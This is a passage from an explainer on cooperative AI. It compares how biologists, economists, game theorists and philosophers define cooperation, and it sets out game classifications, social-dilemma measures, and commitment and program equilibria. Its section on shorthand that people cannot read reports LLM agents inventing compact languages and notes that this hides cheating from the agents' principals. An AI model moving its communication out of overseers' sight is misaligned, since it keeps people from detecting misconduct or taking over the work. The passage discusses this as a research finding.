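Norman took his requirement of a joint intention from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Bratman (1999), in *Shared Cooperative Activity*, points out that two people can paint the same house without acting cooperatively. They may not know about each other, or they may know and not care. Two people who sing a duet, by contrast, each try to respond to what the other intends and does. According to Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, Bratman looks for participants who respond to each other and are committed both to the joint activity and to supporting each other in it.

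Prediction alone does not make an activity shared. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, borrows the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's example of strangers avoiding collisions on a crowded pavement. Each adjusts to what the others will probably do and knows that they are doing the same, but they are not walking together. So the delivery robots would not be acting together even if they could predict each other's movements perfectly.

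Bratman then describes what would be enough for two people to share an intention to travel to Boston:

- Each intends that they travel there together.
- Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out throwing the other person into the boot of the car.
- Each intends their detailed plans to fit together, and intends that they respond to each other along the way.
- Each will keep the intention, other things being equal, if and only if the other does.
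- Each is able to know all of this about the other.

Bratman offers these as sufficient conditions and leaves open whether they are necessary, because other psychological mechanisms might serve the same function. The conditions don't require either traveller to sacrifice anything or the two to be in conflict. The travellers may have different reasons for going and need not owe each other anything. He also mentions people who engage in torture together, so a shared activity need not be good for anyone it affects.

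Other philosophers disagree about what kind of intention cooperation involves. Tuomela (2011), in *Cooperation as Joint Action*, distinguishes "I-mode" cooperation, in which people act together to serve their individual goals, from "we-mode" cooperation, in which they act as a group, and argues that social scientists need both ideas. Blomberg, in *Intentional cooperation*, argues that it can be enough for participants to act as if they were parts of a single, properly functioning body pursuing its goal, without Bratman's interlocking intentions about one another's intentions. None of these accounts applies to a robot that treats its partner as a trolley.

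### A better outcome when a worse one was possible

Dafoe and colleagues judge cooperation by its result, regardless of intention. In a footnote, they describe it as a *Pareto-superior* set of actions, meaning a Pareto improvement on something else that could have happened. When both robots pull in, each is 6 seconds better off than if both had kept going, so they are cooperating. If a barrier forced every robot to the wall, no worse outcome would be possible, so the robots could neither cooperate nor fail to cooperate.

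The footnote is stricter than the paper's general definition because it requires that no party lose. Dafoe and colleagues also mention a looser standard, *Kaldor–Hicks efficiency*. A change that gives one party 10 more and the other 2 less would meet it, because the winner could pay the loser 2 and still be ahead, whether or not it actually pays.

Their definition applies to a combination of actions, whereas experimental economists can classify each player's choice separately. If the second company changes its rule so that its robot keeps going while the first still pulls in, an economist will say that the first robot is cooperating and the second is defecting. In the footnote's sense, this combination is not cooperation relative to both robots keeping going, because it leaves the first robot 4 seconds worse off.

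### The definitions compared

The last column of this table gives the verdict on the original robots, which have separate owners, fixed rules and no agreement.

| Who uses the word | Is intention needed? | Is a cost to the actor needed? | Is a conflict of interest needed? | Must the outcome be good for the group? | Are the robots cooperating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists (West and colleagues) | No | No | No | No, only for the recipient | Depends why the companies keep the rule |
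| Experimental economists and psychologists | No | Yes | Yes | The total rises, but a contributor may lose | Yes |
| Game theorists (Gutierrez and colleagues) | No, but binding agreements must be possible | No | No | No, some players may lose | No |
| Machine learning researchers | No | No | No, the agents share one reward | No, a team can fail at the task | No |
| Multi-agent systems: Doran | No | No | No | No, side effects can spoil it | Yes |
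| Multi-agent systems: Norman | Yes | No | No | It must aim at a common benefit | No |
| Philosophers (Bratman) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Cooperative AI (Dafoe and colleagues) | No | No | No | Yes, and no one may lose | Yes |

Only the experimenters require cooperation to involve a sacrifice or a conflict of interest. Readers who know the Prisoner's Dilemma are therefore likely to assume that the word implies a sacrifice in the other fields too, though most people who use it do not mean that.

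The four refuse for different reasons. Norman and Bratman would change their verdict only if the robots themselves were different. The game theorist would call the game cooperative if the companies could sign a binding contract, and the machine learning researcher would call the task cooperative if the robots shared a reward, even if neither robot's software changed.

### What could a glossary settle?

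We can test whether a disagreement is only about labels by giving both sides all the facts and checking whether they still expect different outcomes or want different things explained. After the merger, the economist and the machine learning researcher agree about the robots' rewards and what the robots will do. They could avoid the confusion by writing "shared-reward task" and "contributing choice", and game theorists could write "game with binding agreements". The two senses of "mutualism" are just as easy to separate.

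A glossary helps only if people use it. Foster (2008), in *Altruism*, labels behaviour that is good for both parties "mutualism", a usage that West and colleagues had advised against a year earlier. They had thanked Foster for comments on their paper. He also counts helping that costs the actor nothing as altruism, whereas West and colleagues require a cost. They admit that redefining terms usually does more harm than good, but their own term "mutual benefit" was partly a redefinition.

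The dispute over strong reciprocity is partly about whether to explain how a behaviour works or why it evolved. West and colleagues illustrate the difference with the zoologist Niko Tinbergen's study of black-headed gulls, which remove broken eggshells from their nests. The gulls do this by responding to objects that are light, frilly-edged and white or egg-coloured. They evolved to do it because predators are then less likely to find the chicks. These explanations do not compete, because neither could replace the other.

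West and colleagues argue that Fehr and Fischbacher answered a "why" question with a "how" answer. A readiness to reward and punish explains how people keep cooperation going, but not why people evolved to have that readiness. West and colleagues suggest that it probably evolved because it usually benefited those who had it, and that people carry the habit into experiments with strangers, where it doesn't benefit them. This is plausible, but they do not test it.

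AI researchers need to keep the same two questions separate. Affonso found that Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperated in the last round of a game. Researchers could ask what happens inside the model when it makes that choice, or what in its training made the choice likely, and answering one question would not answer the other.

The disagreement about intention is also about more than words, because intention affects what agents do when something goes wrong. Suppose one delivery robot loses a wheel in the corridor. The other will pull in to the wall as usual and wait. But if one of Bratman's travellers needed help with the luggage, the other would have a reason to give it, because each intends that they both get to Boston. The difference may not show in a single smooth encounter, but an experimenter could reveal it by changing the circumstances. Researchers therefore need separate words for agents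 that happen to benefit each other and agents that are trying to do something together.

Doran wanted a theory for designers. Given a population of agents, their goals and their environment, it would identify the best pattern of cooperation and the processes to build into the agents to produce it. It would also predict failures. For example, his tower-building robots might be unable to move each other's bricks, or able to move them but unable to detect their colour. They might never choose to help, or they might help each other but spend so long thinking about it that neither tower gets built. In the last case, they cooperate in Doran's sense but may end up worse off than if they had ignored each other. A theory based only on the final result would miss this cooperation.

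West and colleagues also warn that classifying a behaviour is not always the most useful approach. Many bacteria release iron-collecting molecules that their neighbours can also use. Whether this is altruism or mutual benefit depends on effects that are hard to measure. Biologists have still predicted how much of these molecules bacteria should make in different surroundings, and tested the predictions, without deciding which it is. In such cases, West and colleagues suggest describing who loses and who benefits. An AI researcher could do the same for the delivery robots by reporting the 4 seconds lost, the 10 seconds saved, the separate rewards, the absence of any agreement, and the fixed rule with the companies' reasons for keeping it. A reader from any of these fields could then decide whether to call it cooperation.

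## How can shared and opposed interests be described precisely?

A payoff table describes a single situation. To compare many situations, researchers need a way to sort them or to measure how much the players' interests conflict. They have developed several methods, which can give different results for the same game.

### Common interest, mixed motives and pure conflict

Dafoe and colleagues classified situations in their citation study as common-interest, mixed-motive or conflicting-interest. The folding bike sale is mixed-motive, because both principals prefer a sale at $65 to no sale but disagree about whether $65 is better than $38. Cooperation is impossible only in pure conflict, as in chess, where whatever is better for one party is worse for the other.

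Pure conflict almost never occurs with more than two players. Suppose that three players' interests all conflict. Any change that benefits the first player must then harm the other two. But if the same change harms them both, their interests do not conflict with each other. Pure conflict among three players is therefore possible only if they are indifferent to much of what happens, as when each pair plays a separate game in which the remaining player cannot interfere.

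A three-player game can be zero-sum without the players' interests being completely opposed. Suppose three firms divide $90 by majority vote. One firm can gain only if the others lose the same amount between them, yet any two firms can vote to take $45 each and leave the third with nothing.

A side payment can create a common interest even between two players with opposite preferences. Suppose the first player gets 10 from outcome X and 0 from outcome Y, while the second gets 0 from X and 1 from Y. If the first pays the second 2 to accept X, they end up with 8 and 2, and both do better than under Y.

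### The 144 games

David Robinson and David Goforth classified the simplest kind of game, in which two players each have two options. Each player ranks the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), without ties. There are 24 possible rankings for each player, so there are 24 × 24 = 576 combinations. Swapping the rows, the columns or both in the table that represents a game doesn't change the game. Each game is therefore counted four times, which leaves 576 ÷ 4 = 144 distinct games.

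In a game of pure conflict, the second player's ranking is the reverse of the first's, so the first player's 24 possible rankings give 24 ÷ 4 = 6 games. Another 6 are games of pure common interest, in which the two rankings are identical. The other 132 games are mixed-motive. Dafoe and colleagues use this classification to argue that pure conflict is rare among possible games. They believe it is also rare in the real world, but the count cannot show that, because a few of the 144 games might account for most real encounters.

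Robinson and Goforth arranged the games in a "periodic table" linked by swaps of neighbouring ranks. Three such swaps, if made for both players, turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into other well-known games. These are the ranks that each agent gives to the four outcomes:

| Game | Both cooperate | Only its partner cooperates | Neither cooperates | Only it cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
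| Stag Hunt (top two ranks swapped) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Chicken (bottom two swapped) | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Deadlock (middle two swapped) | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

In a Stag Hunt version of the book swap, each agent would rather complete the swap than get the other's book and keep its own. In Chicken, each agent would rather give its book away than have both agents keep theirs. In Deadlock, both prefer no swap to a swap, so they have no cooperation problem to solve.

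Researchers had trouble referring to most of the 144 games because different lists numbered them differently, and readers had to know which list a number came from. Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer numbered only 78, because they counted two games as one if swapping the players turned one into the other. Steven Brams used different numbers and left out every game with an outcome that both players like best. Robinson and Goforth used three-digit codes, beginning with 111 for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

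In *Names for Games*, Bruns (2015) proposed a common naming scheme. It needs only twelve basic names because each player's ranks follow one of twelve patterns, which combine to give 12 × 12 = 144 games. When both players have the same pattern, the game has a single name, such as Stag Hunt. Otherwise, its name combines the names of the two patterns. Suppose the first agent in the book swap has the Prisoner's Dilemma pattern and the second has the Stag Hunt pattern. The first will keep its book whatever the second does. The second, expecting this, will keep its own too, although it was never tempted to cheat. A biologist and a roboticist who have both studied this game could find each other's work by searching for its name.

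Bruns also gave separate names to two games that Robinson and Goforth had both called "Coordination". He kept that name for the game in which a player who aims for the best outcome never risks the worst, and called the other "Assurance".

### When is a game a social dilemma?

Ranks are enough to name a game, but they do not always show whether it is a social dilemma. To identify one, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) use four conditions from Michael Macy and Andreas Flache in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. In their notation, R is an agent's payoff when both cooperate (the "reward"), P is its payoff when both defect (the "punishment"), T is its payoff for defecting against a cooperator (the "temptation"), and S is its payoff for cooperating with a defector (the "sucker" payoff). In the book swap, R = 1, P = 0, T = 1.5 and S = −0.5.

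| Condition | Meaning | Book swap |
|---|---|---|
| R > P | Mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection | 1 > 0 |
| R > S | Mutual cooperation is better than being exploited | 1 > −0.5 |
| 2R > T + S | Mutual cooperation is better than an even chance of exploiting or being exploited | 2 > 1 |
| T > R (*greed*), P > S (*fear*), or both | There is a reason to defect | 1.5 > 1 and 0 > −0.5 |

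The Prisoner's Dilemma involves both greed and fear, Chicken only greed, and Stag Hunt only fear. If an agent believes the other's promise to cooperate, that can remove its fear, which would be enough for it to cooperate in Stag Hunt, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it would still gain by defecting.

We need to know the sizes of the payoffs to check whether 2R exceeds T + S. Suppose that getting a book for nothing were worth 3 instead of 1.5. The ranks would not change, so Bruns would still call the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. But T + S would be 2.5 and 2R only 2, so two agents that met repeatedly would do better by taking turns cheating each other than by always cooperating. Leibo and colleagues would not count this game as a social dilemma.

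*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses a different definition, which requires the group's welfare to rise whenever one more agent cooperates, whatever the others do. The book swap qualifies because the total rises from 0 to 1 when one agent cooperates and to 2 when both do. If a lone cooperator lost 2 instead of 0.5, the game would still meet all four of Macy and Flache's conditions but not this definition, because the first agent to cooperate would lower the total from 0 to −0.5.

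Their definition also depends on how a researcher measures welfare. If welfare means the payoff of the worst-off agent, a lone cooperator lowers it from 0 to −0.5 even in the original book swap. By that measure, the Prisoner's Dilemma is not a social dilemma.

### When no action is called "cooperate"

In most environments where researchers train agents, no single action counts as cooperating in the way that sending a book does. Moving left or picking an apple may help or harm others depending on what else the agent does. Leibo and colleagues therefore apply the words "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies.

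In Leibo and colleagues' game Gathering, two agents collect apples on a grid and can fire a beam at each other. Two hits remove an agent for a while, which leaves the apples to its rival. Agents seldom fired if they had trained where apples were plentiful and removal was brief, and the researchers labelled their policies cooperative. Agents fired often if they had trained where apples were scarce and removal lasted longer, and the researchers used their policies as the defecting ones. They then paired the policies in every combination and averaged the rewards to get two-by-two payoff tables, which they could test against the four conditions. Most of the tables that passed were Prisoner's Dilemmas.

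In Wolfpack, two wolves earn more if they are close together when one of them catches the prey. The same analysis of this game yielded Prisoner's Dilemmas, Chicken or Stag Hunts, depending on the settings.

Such a table doesn't show how hard each policy is to learn. Agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering, where hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, but less in Wolfpack, where hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone. So more capable agents may cooperate less in one environment and more in another, even though both can be reduced to a Prisoner's Dilemma.

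### More than two players

A two-by-two table has no room for a third player. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, use a *Schelling diagram* instead, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. It has two lines, however many players there are. One shows what a player gets by cooperating and the other what it gets by defecting, for each possible number of cooperators among the rest. In the public goods game described earlier, where an experimenter doubles a pot and divides it among four players, the lines pass through these points:

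| Other players who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping the money |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

Hughes and colleagues call a situation a social dilemma if a player does better under full cooperation than under universal defection (here 2 against 1) or when exploited by defectors (2 against 0.5), and also has a reason to defect. That reason can be fear, where defecting yields more than cooperating when few others cooperate, or greed, where it yields more when many do. Here defecting yields 0.5 more in every row, so both are present.

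To draw the diagram for trained agents, researchers need some that reliably cooperate and some that reliably defect. In the game Cleanup, five agents collect apples, which grow only if someone leaves the field to clear waste from the water supply. Hughes and colleagues produced defectors by removing some agents' ability to clean, and encouraged the rest to clean by giving them a small reward for the group's success. The resulting diagram met the conditions for a social dilemma. But it describes only those policies, and agents that cleaned more skilfully or at other times would have produced different lines.

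These conditions allow games in which the group does best if someone defects. In a three-player example from Willis and colleagues, each player gets 2 if all cooperate, for a total of 6. If one defects, it gets 4 and the others get 1.5 each, for a total of 7. Hughes and colleagues would call this a social dilemma, but Willis and colleagues see it as a dilemma combined with a coordination problem, because the players must also settle which of them will defect. The distinction is useful in practice because giving each player a stake in the others' success would make them all want the total of 7, but they would still have to choose who defects.

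### Measuring one game in four ways

Other researchers have tried to describe a game with a single number. In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) measure how much each player must care about the group for the best outcome to become stable. They add a fraction α of the group's total payoff to each player's own payoff. The *selfishness level* is the smallest α at which an outcome with the highest total is a Nash equilibrium.

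In the book swap, mutual cooperation gives each agent 1 and the group 2, so an agent's adjusted payoff is 1 + 2α. If it keeps its book instead, it gets 1.5 and the group gets 1, for an adjusted payoff of 1.5 + α. Cooperation is stable if 1 + 2α is at least 1.5 + α, so α must be at least 0.5. Dividing the defector's gain (0.5) by the group's loss (1) gives the same threshold.

Willis and colleagues object that this extra payoff has to come from somewhere. In their method, the agents share what they already earn. Each keeps a fraction *s* of its reward and gives the rest to the others, and the *self-interest level* is the largest *s* at which every agent prefers to cooperate whatever the others do. In the book swap, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 1.5*s* − 0.5(1 − *s*), or 2*s* − 0.5. It gets 1 by cooperating, so cooperation is better if *s* is below 0.75. The limit is the same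 if its partner defects, so each agent can keep just under three quarters of its reward. This agrees with the selfishness level. With α at 0.5, an agent gives its own payoff a weight of 1.5 and its partner's a weight of 0.5, the same three-to-one ratio as keeping three quarters and giving away one quarter.

With more players, how much of its reward an agent can keep depends on who helps whom. Willis and colleagues compare two three-player games in which a defector gains 1 and a cooperator provides a benefit of 3. If agents must share equally with everyone, each can keep at most three fifths of its reward in either game. But if each cooperator helps only one particular neighbour, an agent needs to share only with the player that can help it, and can keep three quarters.

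Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, answer a different question: how should two players divide the gains if they can sign binding agreements and pay each other? They split the game into a cooperative part, which is the average of the two payoffs, and a competitive part, which is half the difference between them:

| Outcome | Payoffs | Cooperative part, for each agent | Competitive part, for the first agent |
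|---|---|---|---|
| Both send their books | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the first sends | −0.5, 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Only the second sends | 1.5, −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Neither sends | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The highest value of the cooperative part is 1. The competitive part is a zero-sum game in which both agents do best by keeping their books, so it is worth 0 to each. The *coco value* (short for cooperative-competitive value) is the sum of these two values, which is 1 + 0 = 1 for each agent.

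The coco value is more informative when the agents differ. Suppose the second agent loses 1 instead of 0.5 by giving up its book. A swap then gives the first agent 1 and the second 0.5. The average is 0.75, and the competitive part is still worth 0, because neither agent has a stronger threat than keeping its book. Each should therefore get 0.75, which means the first agent pays the second 0.25.

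Kalai and Kalai also show that the main older solutions to bargaining with threats, including those of John Nash, John Harsanyi, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten, all give this same division when two players have full information and can transfer payoffs like money. This unifies the older solutions, but only in a narrow case. An earlier draft, *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games* (2010), explains that the value is harder to define for larger groups because zero-sum games with more than two players have no simple equivalent of the value that each player can guarantee itself. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, provide a firmer foundation for a related value that covers any number of players and accounts for their threats against one another.

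Computer scientists often use the *price of anarchy*, which is the highest possible total payoff divided by the total in the worst Nash equilibrium. It measures how much a group can lose when everyone acts independently. In the book swap it is 2 ÷ 0, which is undefined. If each agent also receives a bonus of 1 whatever happens, their incentives to send or keep their books don't change, but the price of anarchy becomes 4 ÷ 2 = 2. With a bonus of 10, it is 22 ÷ 20 = 1.1, and the problem seems almost to have disappeared.

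The last column of the following table uses Leibo and colleagues' payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, which are 3, 0, 4 and 1. Each is double the corresponding payoff in the book swap, plus 1.

| Measure | What it is for | Book swap | 1 added | 10 added | Doubled, 1 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfishness level | How much players must care about the group | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Self-interest level | How much of their rewards they can keep | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
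| Coco value | What each should get under a binding agreement | 1 | 2 | 11 | 3 |
| Price of anarchy | How much welfare is at risk if they act independently | Undefined | 2 | 1.1 | 3 |

The coco value should change, because it is a payoff and the players do receive the bonus. The changes in the price of anarchy are a problem, because two researchers could report 2 and 3 for strategically the same game. The price of anarchy makes sense only where zero has a natural meaning, as it does for hours of travel or litres of fuel. Payoffs that only represent an agent's preferences have no natural zero.

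The price of anarchy also doesn't show how hard cooperation is to achieve. Suppose the public goods game grows from 4 players to 100, while the experimenter still doubles the pot. Full contribution still doubles the group's wealth, so the price of anarchy stays at 2. But a player who contributes 1 now gets back only 0.02 of it instead of 0.5, and the selfishness level rises from 0.5 to 0.98. Apt and Schäfer prove that the two measures can vary independently, by constructing a Prisoner's Dilemma for every combination of a selfishness level above 0 and a price of anarchy above 1.

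Each of these numbers depends on both the players' preferences and the choices open to them. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood propose a collective alignment measure for how far the preferences themselves agree.

### Measuring games that agents have to learn

These calculations require a complete payoff table, which nobody has for a game like Cleanup. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) estimate the self-interest level by experiment. (In a "Markov" game, the players' actions change the state of the environment, as they do on a grid of apples.) They first train agents that keep all their own rewards, then make them share more and more until the group's total reward stops improving. Starting with selfish agents makes the test harder, because sharing must be strong enough to change habits the agents have already learned.

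In Commons Harvest, apples grow back only if others remain nearby. Groups of up to four selfish agents kept the apples growing, but groups of five or more stripped the patches bare. When seven agents each kept 33% of their rewards and split the rest among the others, they earned an average total of 295. When they kept 29%, the total was 540, and further sharing brought no improvement. Willis and colleagues therefore put the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33. In Clean Up, a seven-player version of the cleaning game, they put it between 0.25 and 0.29. One agent there learned to clean full-time, picking no apples and earning only its share of what the others picked.

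These levels are much lower than the book swap's 0.75, mainly because the groups are larger and each agent divides what it gives away among six others. A fairer comparison is the weight an agent must give to another's reward relative to its own. This weight is one third in the book swap, between one third and two fifths in Commons Harvest, and between two fifths and a half in Clean Up, so the three problems are roughly similar by this measure.

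The difference between Commons Harvest and Clean Up is uncertain. Willis and colleagues used five training runs and treated a drop in the total as real if its p-value was below 0.1. In Clean Up, the drop at 0.29 had a p-value of 0.06, so with the more usual threshold of 0.05, they would have put Clean Up in the same range as Commons Harvest.

The method also showed that Externality Mushrooms, a supposed dilemma, is not one. A red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2 to be shared among all five agents. An agent gets more immediately from eating red, but eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. An agent that eats green mushrooms gains later, when the others eat the new ones, and ends up better off than if it had eaten red. Agents that trained in the full group from the start ate almost only red mushrooms. Sharing rewards did not help, because the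 agents' interests were hardly in conflict. Agents that first trained alone, and then in gradually larger groups, learned to eat more green mushrooms without sharing rewards.

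## Which abilities does cooperation need, and what should each be called?

A measure such as the self-interest level shows how strongly agents' incentives conflict in a situation, but not which abilities they need to cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues sort these abilities into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and illustrate each with a small game in which agents do badly without it.

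### Understanding

Two researchers each choose between problem C and problem D. The second prefers C whatever the first does. The first is happy with either problem, provided that they work on the same one. Dafoe and colleagues call this a *one-sided assurance game*:

| | Second chooses C | Second chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| **First chooses C** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| **First chooses D** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

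Suppose the first researcher thinks the second will choose C with probability *q*. Choosing C is then worth *q* − 0.1(1 − *q*) to the first, and choosing D is worth 1 − *q*. C is better only if *q* is above 1.1 ÷ 2.1, or about 0.52. Someone who knows nothing about the second researcher's tastes might put *q* at 0.5 and choose D. The second will choose C anyway, so the first will get 0 and the second 0.5, instead of 1 each. If the first learns the second's payoffs, they will see that C is better for the second in both rows and choose C too. The second doesn't need to know anything about the first.

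Dafoe and colleagues use "understanding" for any behaviour that takes adequate account of what actions lead to, what others will do, or the beliefs and preferences behind it. The agent need not reason about any of this. Tit for tat qualifies even if it evolved by trial and error, because it suits partners who return both favours and injuries. Other terms for understanding other agents are narrower:

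| Term | Field | What the agent works out about others |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent modelling, teammate modelling | Machine learning | What they will do |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Machine learning | What they want, judging by what they do |
| Theory of mind | Psychology | What they believe, want and intend |
| Recursive beliefs | Game theory | What they believe about its own beliefs, and so on |

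An agent that predicts a partner's next move from the last hundred moves is good at opponent modelling, but it may have no theory of mind. The difference will show when the partner's goal changes and its old moves no longer predict its new ones. The difference also matters when agents try to leave a bad equilibrium. They can learn from experience that their present arrangement works, but they have no experience of a better one, so they must either imagine it or find it by chance.

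More understanding does not always help cooperation. Backward induction predicts defection throughout a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, but only if both players know that the game ends after round ten, know that the other knows, and so on for at least ten levels. Dafoe and colleagues explain that with fewer levels, backward induction does not rule out all cooperation. They cite evidence that people can manage at least seven levels. A fact is *common knowledge* if this chain continues without end, though some researchers consider two or three levels enough in practice.

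### Communication

In a Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Dafoe and colleagues use a version in which hunting hare pays 0 whatever the other hunter does:

| | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunts stag** | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| **First hunts hare** | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

Both hunters may know this table perfectly and still hunt hare, because it is an equilibrium for both to hunt hare, just as it is for both to hunt stag. Hunting stag is worth *q* − 1.2(1 − *q*) to a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag with probability *q*. This is above 0 only if *q* is more than 1.2 ÷ 2.2, or about 0.55. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt stag or hare will therefore hunt hare.

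If one hunter says they will hunt stag and the other believes it, the listener does best to hunt stag too, which gives the speaker a reason to do as they said. The economist Joseph Farrell called such an announcement *self-committing*.

The listener also has good reason to believe the speaker here, because a hare hunter gains nothing by misleading the other. This is not true of every Stag Hunt. In the Stag Hunt version of the book swap, an agent that plans to keep its own book still prefers to receive one, so it would promise to send its book whether or not it meant to. The promise is therefore weaker evidence of what the agent will do, even though the agent would do best to keep its promise if its partner believed it.

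Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that bind nobody and that the sender loses nothing by sending. The more the parties' interests conflict, the less cheap talk achieves. If two drivers are heading for each other and one shouts that it won't swerve, the other may pretend not to hear. A *costly signal* can work where cheap talk fails, because a faker would lose more than it gained. Suppose buyers will pay $50 more for a used laptop if they believe that it works. Every seller's agent will say that it works. But an offer to pay for a month's repairs might cost the seller of a working laptop $10 on average and the seller of a faulty one $90. Only the seller of the working laptop gains by making the offer, so buyers can treat it as evidence that the laptop works, provided that someone will enforce the offer. The political scientist Robert Jervis used the word "index" instead of "signal"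 for behaviour that nobody could fake at all.

Communication also requires *common ground*, the background knowledge that people in a conversation assume they share. It is easy to confuse with common interest. Two rival poker players who speak English have common ground despite their opposing interests, while two robots that earn the same reward lack it if they use different message formats. Dafoe and colleagues treat building common ground as early effort that makes later messages easier to communicate. Scuba divers need to learn only a few hand signs with exact meanings, but people who use American Sign Language for everything have to learn much more.

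The terms *bandwidth* and *latency* come from engineering. Bandwidth is the amount of information a channel carries in a given time, and latency is the delay before the information arrives. Messages take between 3 and 23 minutes to reach Mars, so NASA gives its Perseverance rover general guidance and lets it steer itself. High latency makes understanding more important, because each side has to predict what the other will do before hearing back.

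### Shorthand that people cannot read

Agents built on language models start with English but don't always keep to it. *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for studying how such agents' language changes. In one of its scenarios, described in Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), a cube-shaped alien called a Veyru falls ill on Earth. One agent plays a stranger who can see the patient but knows nothing about its anatomy. Another plays a doctor who knows the medicine but has to rely on the stranger's reports. The patient gets worse the longer they take to communicate.

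Over repeated rounds, agents developed their own vocabularies and grammars. The news report *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026) describes an experiment in which an instruction shrank from a full English sentence to "@D8fB", and the other agent still acted on it correctly. Nobody had told the agents to use a code, and they had no need to hide anything.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found three conditions for a new language to emerge: pressure to be brief, strong models, and a "postmortem" between rounds in which the agents could agree on conventions. Learning an existing language was easier. New agents, including weaker models that could not have invented one, picked it up from use alone. These results fit the idea of common ground as an investment. If agents use 200 words to agree on a shorthand that saves 20 words per message, they make up for those words after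 ten messages. Newcomers skip most of this work because others have already settled the conventions.

The languages were compositional, meaning that agents built messages from parts with their own meanings. In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues wrote that languages invented by machines typically lacked this property. The new agents were trained in human language, which may explain the change, though this training did not keep their messages readable.

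Some researchers want machines to develop such languages. In *When LLMs Develop Languages*, several models invent compact symbols for reasoning, without regard to human readability, and keep the ones that yield correct answers with less text. This saves money, but Schmidt Sciences points out that people who cannot read the messages will find it harder to detect cheating or take over an agent's part in the work. An experimenter who reports that agents have "established common ground" should therefore specify whether the agents' principals share it.

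### Commitment

The drivers who are heading for each other are playing Chicken. Both would like the other to swerve, and both want to avoid a crash:

| | Second swerves | Second drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **First swerves** | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| **First drives straight** | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

If neither driver can tell what the other will do, there is an equilibrium in which each drives straight half the time. They crash in a quarter of their encounters and get 0.75 each on average. If the first driver locks its steering wheel where the second can see it, the second gets 0.5 by swerving and 0 by driving straight, so it swerves, and the first gets 1.5. Dafoe and colleagues use the game to show how commitment can prevent disaster. Only the first driver benefits, because the second gets less than its earlier average of 0.75. If both lock their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

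The result is fairer if the first driver instead commits to swerving if and only if the second does. The second driver then gets 1 by swerving and 0 by driving straight, so both swerve and get 1. But a selfish driver who could make either commitment would lock the wheel.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only the promise with a condition works. If one agent in the book swap binds itself to send its book regardless, the other gets 1.5 by keeping its own and only 1 by sending it. Dafoe and colleagues therefore classify commitments by whether they carry conditions and by how many parties must consent to them:

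| | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| **Unilateral** (one party can make it alone) | A large firm adopts a technical standard | A US state promises its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, if enough other states do the same |
| **Multilateral** (several must consent) | Two firms sign an agreement to use the same standard | A buyer and a seller sign a contract that requires payment only on delivery |

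Several commitments of one kind can together amount to a commitment of another kind, as the states' promises do. Each state makes its promise alone and sets a condition, but once enough states have promised, the result is the same as a joint agreement without conditions.

A *commitment device* is whatever makes a party keep its word. A "soft" device changes the party's incentives, for example by a fine, and a "hard" one removes options, as when an invading general burns his own boats. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a gradual version called disarmament, in which the players take turns giving up options and each checks that the other has done so before continuing. Finding out whether such a sequence can reach a good outcome is *NP-hard*, which means no known method is fast in every case. But if the players can also rule out choosing at random, they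 can always reach cooperation. Software may make this easier, because a developer can add code that excludes certain random choices.

### Programs that read each other's code

People find it hard to make a conditional commitment alone, but a program can contain one in a few lines. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds with $10,000 each left to give. Each fund values a dollar given to fight global warming at 2, whichever fund gives it, and a dollar spent cleaning its own town's streets at 3.

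If both funds clean streets, each values the result at 30,000. If both give to fight global warming, each values it at 40,000. If only one gives to fight global warming, that fund values the result at 20,000 and the other values it at 50,000. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both clean streets.

Each fund could instead submit a program that reads the other program's code before choosing. The simplest solution is a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. If both funds submit it, both give to fight global warming. If one submits anything else, the other fund's program spends that fund's money on its own streets, and the fund that changed gets at most 30,000, so neither gains by changing. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz called such a result a *program equilibrium*, meaning a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. Several economists had described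 the copy test earlier.

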